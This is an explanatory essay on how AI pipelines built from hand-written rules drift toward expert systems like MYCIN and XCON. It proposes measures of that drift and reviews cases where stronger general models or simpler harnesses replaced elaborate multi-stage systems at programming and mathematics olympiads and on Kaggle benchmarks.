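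In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance asking banks to document their models well enough for an outsider to understand them, and to have independent staff validate them. It also warned of risks from models that depend on one another. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank uses several models to process each loan application, the new guidance may cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not the language model that reads the applicant's documents. Dividing the work can bring part of it under the guidance and give the bank more to validate, but the guidance does not recommend either a pipeline or a single model.

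## How a pipeline turns into an expert system

Most of the checks, output forms and routing tables that let an operator control a pipeline are hand-written if-then rules. A dozen are easy to manage, but expert systems consisted almost entirely of such rules, sometimes thousands of them. Two of the best documented, MYCIN and XCON, show what rules can achieve and how much work they take to maintain.

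### MYCIN and its 450 rules

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Major Lessons from This Work*, its knowledge base contained 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards. To check whether a particular bacterium was the cause, it looked up the rules that could lead to that conclusion and tested their conditions. It prompted the doctor to enter anything it couldn't derive from other rules.

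A rule also had a number, the certainty factor, for how strongly the evidence e supported the hypothesis h. For evidence in favour, it approximated

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raises the probability of a streptococcal infection from 20% to 60%, the factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a). Buchanan and Shortliffe later conceded that the theoretical justification was flawed, because the experts' numbers mixed how likely an infection was with how important it was to treat.

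MYCIN still performed well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists among the physicians scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the study supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better.

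MYCIN could also explain some of its reasoning. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that would use the answer, and a second WHY showed the rule that would use the first one's conclusion. HOW showed the rules that had established a fact. These explanations came from the program's record of its steps, so they couldn't leave out a rule that had affected the result. But they couldn't explain why a rule held. A rule from A to B might condense a chain of causes, A → A₁ → A₂ → B, whose middle steps nobody had written down. When the team tried to teach students with the same knowledge base, it found that the rules didn't form a coherent picture of medicine.

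Hospitals never used MYCIN on their wards, and the team stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. Each consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. The program also needed expensive machines that hospitals didn't have. Buchanan and Shortliffe called it naive to have thought that a proven need and good performance would be enough for doctors to adopt the program.

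### XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

XCON, first called R1, was a commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, sold its VAX machines as combinations of parts, about 90 in a typical system, and some orders contained parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a program that checked each order, added or substituted parts and drew diagrams of where everything went. Digital had already tried to automate this task three times. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), those attempts failed partly because conventional code made it hard to change pieces of knowledge or see how they interacted.

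By 1986, XCON configured more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that the program repaid its development cost every few months, which fits that figure. Turning the prototype into the finished product took over 50 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that comes to $5 million, or less than three months of savings.

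XCON's 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, and the number grew quickly. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) reports about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 by the time of writing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that there were 6,200 by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

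Bobrow and colleagues classified 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. About half refined what XCON already did, most of them in major ways. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables. Even a perfect first version would therefore have needed many new rules, because Digital kept launching products and expanding what the program had to do. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's first maintenance team had no training in the language XCON was written in, and needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before it could take over.

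### Brittleness and the knowledge bottleneck

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) calls expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers intended and usually can't detect their own limits. When MYCIN was given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too, so McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well provided its user had the common sense it lacked.

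MYCIN also returned "unrecognized response" when someone entered a bacterium missing from its knowledge base. The program was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, for example. An expert could add a rule through an editor, and it took effect at once, but somebody had to notice the gap first. MYCIN also accepted McCarthy's entry of an amniotic fluid sample from a male patient, even though the team had already given it a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, to prevent pointless questions. Even with more medical expertise, nobody would have written down every fact of that kind.

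Buchanan and Shortliffe called getting knowledge out of experts the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. It was slow because experts found it much easier to criticise a program's answer to a particular case than to state a rule in the abstract, and their first rules were often too general. A trained intermediary, the knowledge engineer, had to turn their comments into rules that covered the whole range of cases. Experts also disagreed. The oil-services company Schlumberger built a system to interpret measurements from boreholes, and learned only late in the project that its expert worked in a very different style from others in the field. MYCIN's team had no tool for reaching agreement between experts, so it put one person, the "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

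Rules also make it easy to put off a redesign. Buchanan and Shortliffe admitted that they were "always tempted to add more parameters and rules" before changing the whole approach, and so were slow to correct fundamental limitations. Engineers who maintain a pipeline face the same temptation each time it fails.

### How the rules accumulate in the claims pipeline

The insurer's car-damage pipeline starts with four components, a short controller and a dozen rules. In its first spring, a hailstorm produces claims with more than a hundred dents per car. The coding model prices each dent separately, so several payouts exceed the value of the car. Retraining the vision model would take weeks, so an engineer spends an afternoon adding a rule that prices damage by panel, regardless of the number of dents, if the driver mentions hail.

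In summer the search component keeps missing a clause that waives the €300 excess for glass, because the damage list has "windscreen" where the policy has "glazing". The engineer adds another rule that waives the excess if any item on the damage list is glass. Both rules work well on the claims that prompted them.

Then hail breaks a car's glass roof and dents its bonnet. The hail rule prices the roof as a steel panel, at €400, and the bonnet at €450. The glass rule waives the excess on the whole claim, so the pipeline pays €850. It should pay €1,550, which is €1,400 for the glass roof plus €450 for the bonnet, minus the €300 excess on the bonnet. Testing each rule alone would not have revealed the mistake. The engineer adds an exception for glass roofs and another that limits the waiver to the glass part of a claim. The result now also depends on the order in which the controller applies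 the rules.

The number of pairs of rules that might interact grows much faster than the number of rules:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Twelve rules form 66 pairs, 240 form 28,680, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. Most pairs never apply to the same claim, but somebody has to know which ones do.

Some interactions depend on a constant that many rules share. MYCIN ignored conclusions with a certainty factor below 0.2, and its developers sometimes chose the factors with that threshold in mind. Two rules with a factor of 0.1 each give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so together they were just too weak to put streptococcus on the list of suspected organisms. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would have let them do so without anyone editing either rule. The insurer has a similar constant if its controller sends every damage reading below 80% confidence to a person, because engineers will write later rules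 assuming that those claims have already been removed.

In the last step of the drift, claims arrive that nobody foresaw. One driver describes the storm in Portuguese, so the hail rule, which looks for an English word, doesn't apply. Another driver's new windscreen has a camera behind it that a garage must recalibrate, but the damage form's list of 60 parts doesn't include the camera. MYCIN would at least have rejected an unknown term. The insurer's vision model has to choose from the list, so it may pick the closest match, and the claim then proceeds without the error being flagged.

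Each of these decisions was reasonable, since each rule was the easiest fix available that week. The fixed table that assigns a model to each task type is a set of rules of the same kind, but it stays manageable because it has only one entry per task type. Exceptions can multiply for as long as claims keep failing.

### Measuring the drift

An operator can follow this process with four measures, which it can take from its code and run records.

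The simplest measure of how far a pipeline has drifted toward an expert system is its number of rules. The count should include conditions in the controller, entries in routing tables, restrictions in output forms and every "always" or "never" in a prompt, because each is a decision that somebody has to maintain. The share of rules that engineers change in a year is also informative. A pipeline with 300 rules, 3% of which change each year, is in much better condition than one with 100 rules, half of which change.

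The share of requests that follow a path written in advance shows how much the designers have decided rather than left to a model or a person. In a fixed pipeline the share is 100% from the first day, so this measure is mainly useful where a model directs the work. Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, distinguishes six levels of control over an agent. At the lowest level, the model chooses among actions without instructions. The next four add instructions, grounding in data, variables and fixed actions, and the highest is a full script. Because a yes-or-no count of requests is crude, an operator could instead record the level of each step and check whether the average rises over time.

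The share of failures fixed by a new rule is

F = failures repaired by adding a rule or exception / all failures repaired

The alternatives are to improve a model, widen an interface, correct the data or remove a rule. Digital's team sorted XCON's problem reports into wrong part descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. The insurer could use similar categories. If F stays close to 1 for months, the insurer's engineers have probably stopped asking whether the form or the division into sub-tasks is the problem.

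The most important measure is success on kinds of request that appeared after the rules were written. The operator notes the date of the latest rule, collects later claims of kinds that no rule, prompt or training example of its own had covered, and scores them separately. Overall accuracy hides these claims. If the pipeline handles 96% of familiar claims and 40% of new kinds correctly, and new kinds make up 5% of the total, its overall accuracy is

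0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40% = 93.2%

which looks healthy. The score for new kinds needs a reasonable number of cases, though. With 40 claims, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 55%.

A pipeline may be turning into an expert system when the number of rules grows every quarter, nearly all repairs add another rule, and the pipeline performs poorly on anything new. These signs matter together, and no single measure proves the change. XCON had thousands of rules and was still worth running. An operator that sees all three signs can rerun stored claims with each rule switched off in turn to find out which rules still help.

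### Microsoft moves copying from the model to code

A recent case from Microsoft shows why engineers add such structure. A team there wanted to turn the logs of industrial shifts into structured summaries for the incoming crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Its prototype gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports that every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The model had left out fields or returned empty lists, so a crew might have seen no pending tasks when there were some.

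The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log. Code now copies the values that did, which covers more than half the fields, such as times, record numbers and severity levels. The model handles only what needs interpretation, such as which section a record belongs in or whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift. It labels each answer with the original record's number. When code merges the answers, it builds every record from the log and adds only the fields assigned to the model. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the discrepancy. Finally, the model links each conclusion to the records that support it, a step Microsoft describes as the least validated.

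On 15 synthetic logs, the new design raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%, or seven logs. In all eight failures, the operator had recorded no system conditions for the shift. For these cases, the team wrote code that adds an entry stating what it checked and that it found nothing. This raised the share to 73% and then to 100%, and the result held when the team switched to other models.

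Completeness is a limited measure, because a summary counts as complete if every section has content, whether or not the model put the right records there. The later fixes also passed when tested on the same 15 logs where the problems had appeared, so the 100% doesn't show how the design would handle new logs. Microsoft says that it used no real operational data and that no subject expert had checked the classification of fields. It also doesn't compare the design with an enforced output form, which would have guaranteed that the missing fields existed, though not that they had content.

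By the measures above, F was 8 out of 8, because code repaired every remaining failure. Success on later kinds of log is unknown. Most of this code, however, does not contain expert knowledge in MYCIN's sense. Copying a time from one record to another has one right answer, so using a model for it can only add mistakes. Only the special cases for empty shifts resemble an expert system, and there may be more of them once real crews start writing the logs.

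### Salesforce adds scripts to its agents

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made a similar change to Agentforce, an agent platform that many companies use. In October 2025 it introduced Agent Script, a language for writing fixed business logic into agents (Salesforce, 2025). The new version of Agentforce, generally available since February 2026, uses what the company calls hybrid reasoning, in which ordinary software carries out the fixed steps and a model handles the rest.

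The company's main reason was that agents did not reliably follow procedures. They had no record of which mandatory steps a customer had completed, so they sometimes returned to a finished step and looped. Salesforce explains that it was impossible to build a dependable sequence because agents couldn't enforce the order of steps. Salesforce's customers had tried to solve this by adding instructions to the prompt. According to Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, Agent Script turns words like "always", "before" and "never" into logic that the software executes every time.

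A Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare, and that models drift or drop instructions as workflows become more complex. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that follows each of five required steps 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole procedure only 59% of the time. But the executive offered 90% as an example of an inadequate standard, not as a measured success rate for Agentforce, and the claim that scripts get the rules right every time comes from Salesforce, which sells them. Measuring how much the scripts help would require running scripted and unscripted agents on the same requests, including some that the scripts' writers hadn't anticipated.

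Salesforce also describes a problem that it solved without a script. One of its own agents, which advised customers on connecting other products, needed to be helpful without generating business for competitors. After watching the agent in live use, Salesforce solved this by instructing it to act in the customer's best interest "while maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee". A list of forbidden products would have needed an update for every new competitor, whereas this instruction leaves the judgement to the model. A script is better suited to checking whether a customer has completed a mandatory step, which software can store as a fact, than to enforcing loyalty to an employer, which is hard to write as a condition.

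### When rules are the better choice

Rules work best where the correct answer is known, stable for a while and easy to check. The €300 excess is a good example, because the contract states it and the insurer has to apply it to every customer in the same way. XCON's task was similar, since a set of parts either fits together or doesn't. XCON's configurations were also more uniform than those of human editors, and this consistency let Digital tune its factory to them.

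The largest cost of XCON's rules was skilled labour, and models can now do much of that work. A coding model can read a failed claim, propose a rule, write a test for it and rerun all the stored claims to see what else changes. MYCIN's team considered a program to extract rules from medical articles, but decided that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules directly. Current language models can read articles without that preparation, so they could draft a rule for a new disease or a new car part soon after someone describes it.

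Automatic maintenance still has to identify what to change. The MYCIN researchers called this the credit assignment problem, working out which of several chained rules caused a bad result, and they left most of it to human experts. Models remain unreliable at the equivalent task in pipelines, where even good methods miss the exact faulty step in many failures. A model that misidentifies the faulty component will write a rule that hides the symptom. Models also can't settle what the insurer wants when its assessors disagree about a borderline case. If adding a rule takes almost no effort, a pipeline can reach XCON's size in months instead of years.

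The more serious objection is that rules limit a system to what somebody foresaw, however easy they are to write. A model that maintains the rules can add one for recalibrating cameras after the first few claims go wrong, but the customers who made those claims will already have received the wrong sum. A model that handles claims directly might know about recalibration from its general training and get the first claim right.

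Rules can also lose their value suddenly. Bobrow and colleagues describe a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a disk unit, which took up 30 to 50% of the repair group's resources. Work on the prototype stopped for three months. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board, which technicians could simply swap, so the prototype's knowledge was obsolete. A new model can similarly make hand-written stages in a pipeline unnecessary.

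This suggests that the insurer should write rules for obligations and facts, such as the excess, payment limits and required checks, but be much more hesitant to write them for judgements about damage. The hail rule falls between these two categories. It fixed a real failure, but it relied on the word "hail" instead of recognising hail damage, which a better vision model could do from the photograph. An expiry date on such a rule would force someone to check later whether it is still needed.

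### How a pipeline with learned components differs

Even a pipeline with hundreds of rules differs from MYCIN, which relied on a doctor to examine the patient, interpret the findings and type them in as single words or standard phrases. Bobrow and colleagues advised against building expert systems for problems that needed an understanding of English, complicated spatial models or much common sense. The insurer's vision and language models do much of this work. Its rules only have to connect the models' results, so the pipeline needs far fewer rules for the same coverage.

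Learned components also respond to unfamiliar input differently from expert systems, which stop or apply whatever rules happen to match. A vision model will usually recognise a headlight even if it has never seen that particular one before. This makes the pipeline less brittle but its mistakes harder to notice, because a wrong guess has the same form as a correct answer.

Expert systems are still easier to explain, because an auditor can read the hail rule but not how the vision model reached its output. As rules accumulate, the operator has to maintain the pipeline like an expert system, but it is still less transparent than one.

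The rules of a pipeline may be even harder to maintain than MYCIN's were. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* stresses that the program clearly separated its medical knowledge from the procedures that used it. All the rules had the same form and were in one place, so software could check a new rule for overlap with the others. Each rule also had a record of its author, date and justification. A pipeline's rules tend to be scattered over controller code, prompts, routing tables and output forms, which makes the pipeline resemble the conventional programs that had failed Digital before XCON. Microsoft's team avoided some of this scattering by listing in one file which fields belong to code and which to the model. The insurer could list all its rules in one file too, and store the claim that prompted each rule alongside it for use as a test.

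### What "general" should mean here

The word "general" can refer to several properties that don't always go together. MYCIN's team removed the medical rules from the program and kept the inference engine, which they called EMYCIN. Others could add rules for a different subject, and the team demonstrated it in several areas of medicine, electronics, tax advice and software consulting. EMYCIN was general in that it could be reused, but Buchanan and Shortliffe themselves described its generality as "strongly bounded". Each new subject required new rules, and the engine only suited problems where a program weighs a fixed set of evidence for and against a list of known answers. It was a poor fit for planning, or for monitoring a patient as new data arrived.

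"General-purpose" also commonly means broad. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, for instance, refers to a wide range of distinct tasks. A pipeline with 200 routes, each for a known type of claim, is broad by that standard, but it may fail on a type of claim it has no route for.

For comparing a pipeline with a single model, the useful meaning is success on kinds of request the operator did not prepare for, without new rules or further training. This is the opposite of the first half of McCarthy's description of brittleness, and the fourth measure above tests it. A request may be new to the insurer even if the model saw many like it in training. The comparison is still valid because it concerns how much the insurer has to foresee.

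The second half of brittleness is a failure to recognise limits, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose two systems each face 60 insurance claims of new kinds and settle 24 correctly. The first hands 30 of the rest to a person and pays 6 wrongly, while the second hands over 6 and pays 30 wrongly. Their success rates are identical, but the second system costs the insurer far more. A test of generality should therefore report correct results, handovers and unnoticed errors separately.

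Generality in this sense is a property of the whole system, not only the model. A vision model may recognise the camera behind the windscreen but be unable to report it because the damage form has no entry for it. The insurer could test for this by adding a free-text line to the form and counting how often the model uses it to report damage that the 60 listed parts don't cover.

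## When a stronger general model makes the stages unnecessary

A stronger model might not need the insurer's hail rule or the division into four stages. In early 2024, the trend was towards more stages. Zaharia and colleagues reported that 60% of companies' language-model applications retrieved documents before answering, and that 30% chained several steps. A chaining method from Microsoft had just beaten GPT-4's accuracy on medical exams by 9%. Later comparisons suggest that some such gains disappear as models improve, but most of these comparisons change more than one thing at a time.

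### Two OpenAI systems at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics gives school students six programming problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks with different input limits, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, the system OpenAI entered in 2024. OpenAI trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming problems and built a pipeline around the resulting model for this one contest.

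The pipeline split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote code to generate 256 test inputs per subtask and code to reject inputs that broke the problem's rules. Programs that gave the same output on every test input went into one cluster, since they probably used the same method.

Next, the pipeline scored each program by combining a learned estimate of quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public tests. Each cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads. The pipeline then submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. Once it had solved a subtask, it discarded any program for a broader subtask that disagreed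 with that solution.

o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, close to the middle of the human field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, so the selection steps were worth 57 points. When OpenAI lifted the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write programs good enough for gold, but the pipeline could not pick them out.

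OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer model with much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each whole problem, without separate prompts for subtasks. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, with no clusters or tuned penalties. o3 scored 395.64. On problems where an answer is hard to check, it often also wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with those of the fast one, so it had learned in training part of what OpenAI's engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

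The two systems differ in model and training as well as in pipeline. The o3 version in this test had more training and fresher data, and OpenAI ran it after the contest, though the data ended before the olympiad and a search found none of the problems in it. The result shows that a stronger model with a simple method can beat a weaker one with an elaborate pipeline. OpenAI reports no run of o3 with o1-ioi's clustering and ranking, so those stages might still have added points. o3 also relied on outside software to sample programs and select some of them.

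Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, separate the effects better because OpenAI added the parts one at a time.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi's model (o1 with more coding training) | 1,807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full selection pipeline | 2,214 |
| An early version of o3, without the pipeline | 2,724 |

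The pipeline added 407 points. Of these, 285 came from discarding programs that fail a public test, which takes a few lines of code, and the other 122 came from the more elaborate steps.

### DeepMind's systems at the mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind made a similar change between two mathematics olympiads. In 2024 it used two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry. Its predecessor, AlphaGeometry, had combined a language model with a symbolic deduction program and solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems. People first had to translate the 2024 problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

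In 2025 DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general model that reasons for longer. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit, and earned 35 points, enough for gold. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) adds that this score was officially certified and that an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI earned the same score.

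Again the model had improved along with the method, and the two olympiads set different problems. But a gold-medal score no longer required a separate formal translation stage. The drawback of dropping it was that human graders had to judge Deep Think's proofs, whereas a computer had checked every step of AlphaProof's.

### One long session against elaborate harnesses

A fairer test holds the model fixed and changes only the software around it. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), working at the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, ran such a test in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. Their main benchmark was MLE-bench, in which an agent builds machine-learning models for past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its result would have won one against the human entries. In the main comparisons, every agent had 24 hours on the same hardware.

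They began with ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. The largest effect came from letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of only writing a script for other software to run. They then compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution to improve next, such as always taking the best one so far. The largest average difference between any two rules was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60. That range includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that either rule was better.

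Removing the search rules worked at least as well. The resulting agent, Malena, works in one session for the whole 24 hours, with tools for submitting results, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. It gets a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. Malena won medals significantly more often than agents using any of the four search rules.

The team then added ways of dividing the work. In the delegation test, Malena could start background subagents, and the prompt encouraged it to do so. In two other versions, three copies of Malena worked in parallel, with or without a tool for messaging one another. The table shows the results on 14 competitions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

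| Version | Average percentile | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 [62.5, 70.0] | 55.7% [48.2, 62.9] |
| With delegation | 63.6 [59.3, 68.3] | 45.2% [38.1, 54.8] |
| Three in parallel | 67.8 [64.6, 70.6] | 52.4% [42.8, 61.9] |
| Three in parallel, with messages | 58.9 [53.5, 64.1] | 33.3% [23.8, 40.5] |

The medal rate was ten points lower with delegation, but the intervals overlap, so the test does not establish that delegation does harm, and it shows no sign of a benefit. Messages between the parallel copies did lower the medal rate, and the whole interval for that version lies below the interval for a single session. Without messages, the three copies produced slightly better solutions than one session, but choosing among them by the agents' own validation scores often missed the best one.

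Malena got no measurable gain from fresh subagents, so a fresh context alone may not explain why Arya and Jain got higher scores by delegating to a cheaper model. But building web applications is a different job, and Arya and Jain's lead model had guidance on what to delegate, so the question remains open.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses, some of which coordinate teams of agents. They tested 17 combinations of harness and model on 30 competitions. With frontier models, Malena matched or beat every other harness. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the others. But with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model, Malena was behind on average to MLEvolve, which builds a tree of candidate solutions, though the intervals for the medal rate overlapped.

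The team also tested agents on 40 open research tasks from a newer benchmark, NatureBench, and counted how often each agent beat the best published result. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat it on 21.7% of tasks and the harness AiScientist on 17.5%. With Kimi K3, the two were effectively tied, at 26.7% and 27.1%.

Tokens for an average run with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 in the single session, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because Malena sends its whole history to the model at every turn. The difference mattered little here because renting the hardware for a day cost $24 to $85. It would matter more to an insurer, which wouldn't need to rent a graphics card for a day to process a claim.

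The intervals reflect how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same competitions, not how much they might vary on other kinds of work. The team debugged the rival harnesses and tried different settings for them, but it may still have tuned its own agent better. On Kaggle tasks, an agent can also estimate its score on data it has set aside, so it can tell whether a change helped, whereas an insurer's model has no such score when it judges whether a mark on a sill is rust.

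### One model playing every role

Many multi-agent workflows already use a single model, with a different prompt for each role. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one continuous conversation can replace such a workflow under three conditions: tools always return the same result for the same input, the controller chooses the next step only from what is visible in the conversation and the tool results, and the model makes either the same random choices in both versions or none. The proof relies on the fact that the same model, given the same text at each step, gives the same probabilities for what comes next.

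One conversation can also be cheaper, because the software can store and reuse its computations for earlier text. Suppose a workflow has five steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to a shared history. Separate calls would process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens, while a single conversation would process only the 5,000 new ones. The saving is smaller if the provider charges for reading stored text, and those charges made up most of Malena's $12.12.

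The experiments used GPT-4o mini and two methods that design workflows automatically, AFlow and OneFlow. On six tests of programming, mathematics and question answering, OneFlow's workflows averaged 79.0 with separate agents and 79.4 in one conversation. AFlow's fell from 78.9 to 77.7, mainly because of a 3.7-point drop on questions that require facts from several documents. The estimated cost fell by 20% for OneFlow and 35% for AFlow, but these estimates assume ideal reuse of stored text, and the models are small and old.

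The proof does not cover workflows that mix different models, because one model cannot reproduce another's answers and different models can't share stored computations. In a pilot test, AFlow designed a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed workflow beat the best single-model workflow on two of six tests, by 0.1 and 0.4 points, tied on one, and trailed on three by 2.0 to 5.1 points. This is weak evidence against mixing models because it covers only one automatic design. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* suggests that a well-designed mix could be very useful, such as one that uses a small model for simple tasks and a strong one for complex tasks.

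In these experiments, every role could see everything that came before it. Merging the insurer's steps this way might leave accuracy unchanged, but it would expose the component that acts to text written by outsiders.

### Where added structure still raises scores

A specialised system scored 535.4 of 600 points at the 2026 informatics olympiad, where the best student scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Nvidia trained the system, its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, on solutions written by a stronger general model, GLM 5.2. The team ran it during the contest, outside the official ranking, with the same time and submission limits as the students.

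The team's refinement method, GenCorrect, normally has five rounds. In each, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and software submits ten that differ from one another. The contest's grader returns a score for every subtask. Those scores and three of the earlier programs go into the prompt for the next round. On the 2025 problems, this raised the average score of an earlier version of the specialised model from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five.

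For the live contest, the team expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked them with tests the model had written, much as o1-ioi's pipeline had done. The live score was well within the range of five later runs of the standard method on the 2026 problems (495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72), so the extra steps may have contributed little.

The case for refinement is stronger than the case for specialisation. With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, GLM 5.2 earned 66.0% of the points and the specialised model that learned from it earned 59.4%. Ficek and colleagues used their own models for the contest, so the result does not show whether GLM 5.2 would have done better with the same refinement. The grader's scores help because they give a model new information that it cannot reliably work out for itself. GenCorrect is simpler than o1-ioi's pipeline in one respect, because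 the model decides which subtasks to work on. The live run used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so most operators could not run this kind of search.

Changing only the harness can still improve a fixed model's performance. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that edits the harness for each new task. After the agent attempts the task, an editor model proposes two changed harnesses. The agent tries both, and the editor combines the changes that seemed to help for a final attempt. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5, this raised scores by up to 11.5 points on office tasks, 4.5 points on longer professional jobs and 11.8 percentage points on legal work.

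However, the method attempts each task four times, while the original harness attempts it once. The usual editor was Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the gain may come from a second model's advice, although Xu and colleagues report that scores also improved when one model served as both agent and editor. The experiment shows that a harness fitted to the task can help, but not that a fixed, hand-built one is worthwhile.

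Some examples with the strongest current models come from research mathematics. Liu describes Pharos, in which a main agent assigns lines of attack to several workers and a separate verifier checks every result. A group of mathematicians had guided GPT-6 Astra through many rounds without getting a new proof related to the Hartshorne conjecture, in algebraic geometry. With the same model and no human help, Pharos found a proof in just under 20 hours. It established 273 intermediate results, only four of which the final proof used. Liu selected the examples and helped develop the systems, and Pharos used far more computation than a chat session. Still, the task took much longer than a typical coding task and had no score to show whether the agent was getting closer to a proof.

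### What a model can learn from its harness

If a harness, or scaffold, improves a model, developers can try to train the same behaviour into the model and then remove the harness. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, explain when this should work. They tested small networks on two tasks, completing nested brackets and solving a box-pushing puzzle, and found that adding a search program improved the results. A network of the same size trained on records of those searches never matched the original network with its search program, but larger networks matched and eventually outperformed it.

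Their theoretical argument uses a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a street runs from junction u to junction v takes one table lookup. Finding out whether any route leads from s to t takes many lookups and a record of the junctions already reached. A harness can keep that record and find the answer with at most N² lookups for N junctions. A network without a harness has a fixed number of layers, so it does only a limited amount of step-by-step work for each token it writes.

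Gai and colleagues prove that such a network cannot answer every question of this kind if its written reasoning is no longer than

c · log₂(n + 1)

tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is any constant. The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe. Roughly, this means that a circuit of fixed depth cannot solve every route-finding problem.

For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, so the theorem concerns models that answer almost at once. In Nvidia's tests on olympiad problems, GLM 5.2 wrote about 86,000 tokens per attempt. The theorem therefore does not limit current reasoning models in this way. It is also consistent with what happened with o3, which had more training and could reason at length. In an experiment on arithmetic, a network that wrote out nearly every step also matched one with a search program around it.

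The same pattern appeared with a pretrained language model. Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6% of a set of competition problems when a harness called it 85 times per problem and merged the answers. After training on such runs, it reached only about 36% with a single answer, but a 4-billion-parameter version closed the gap.

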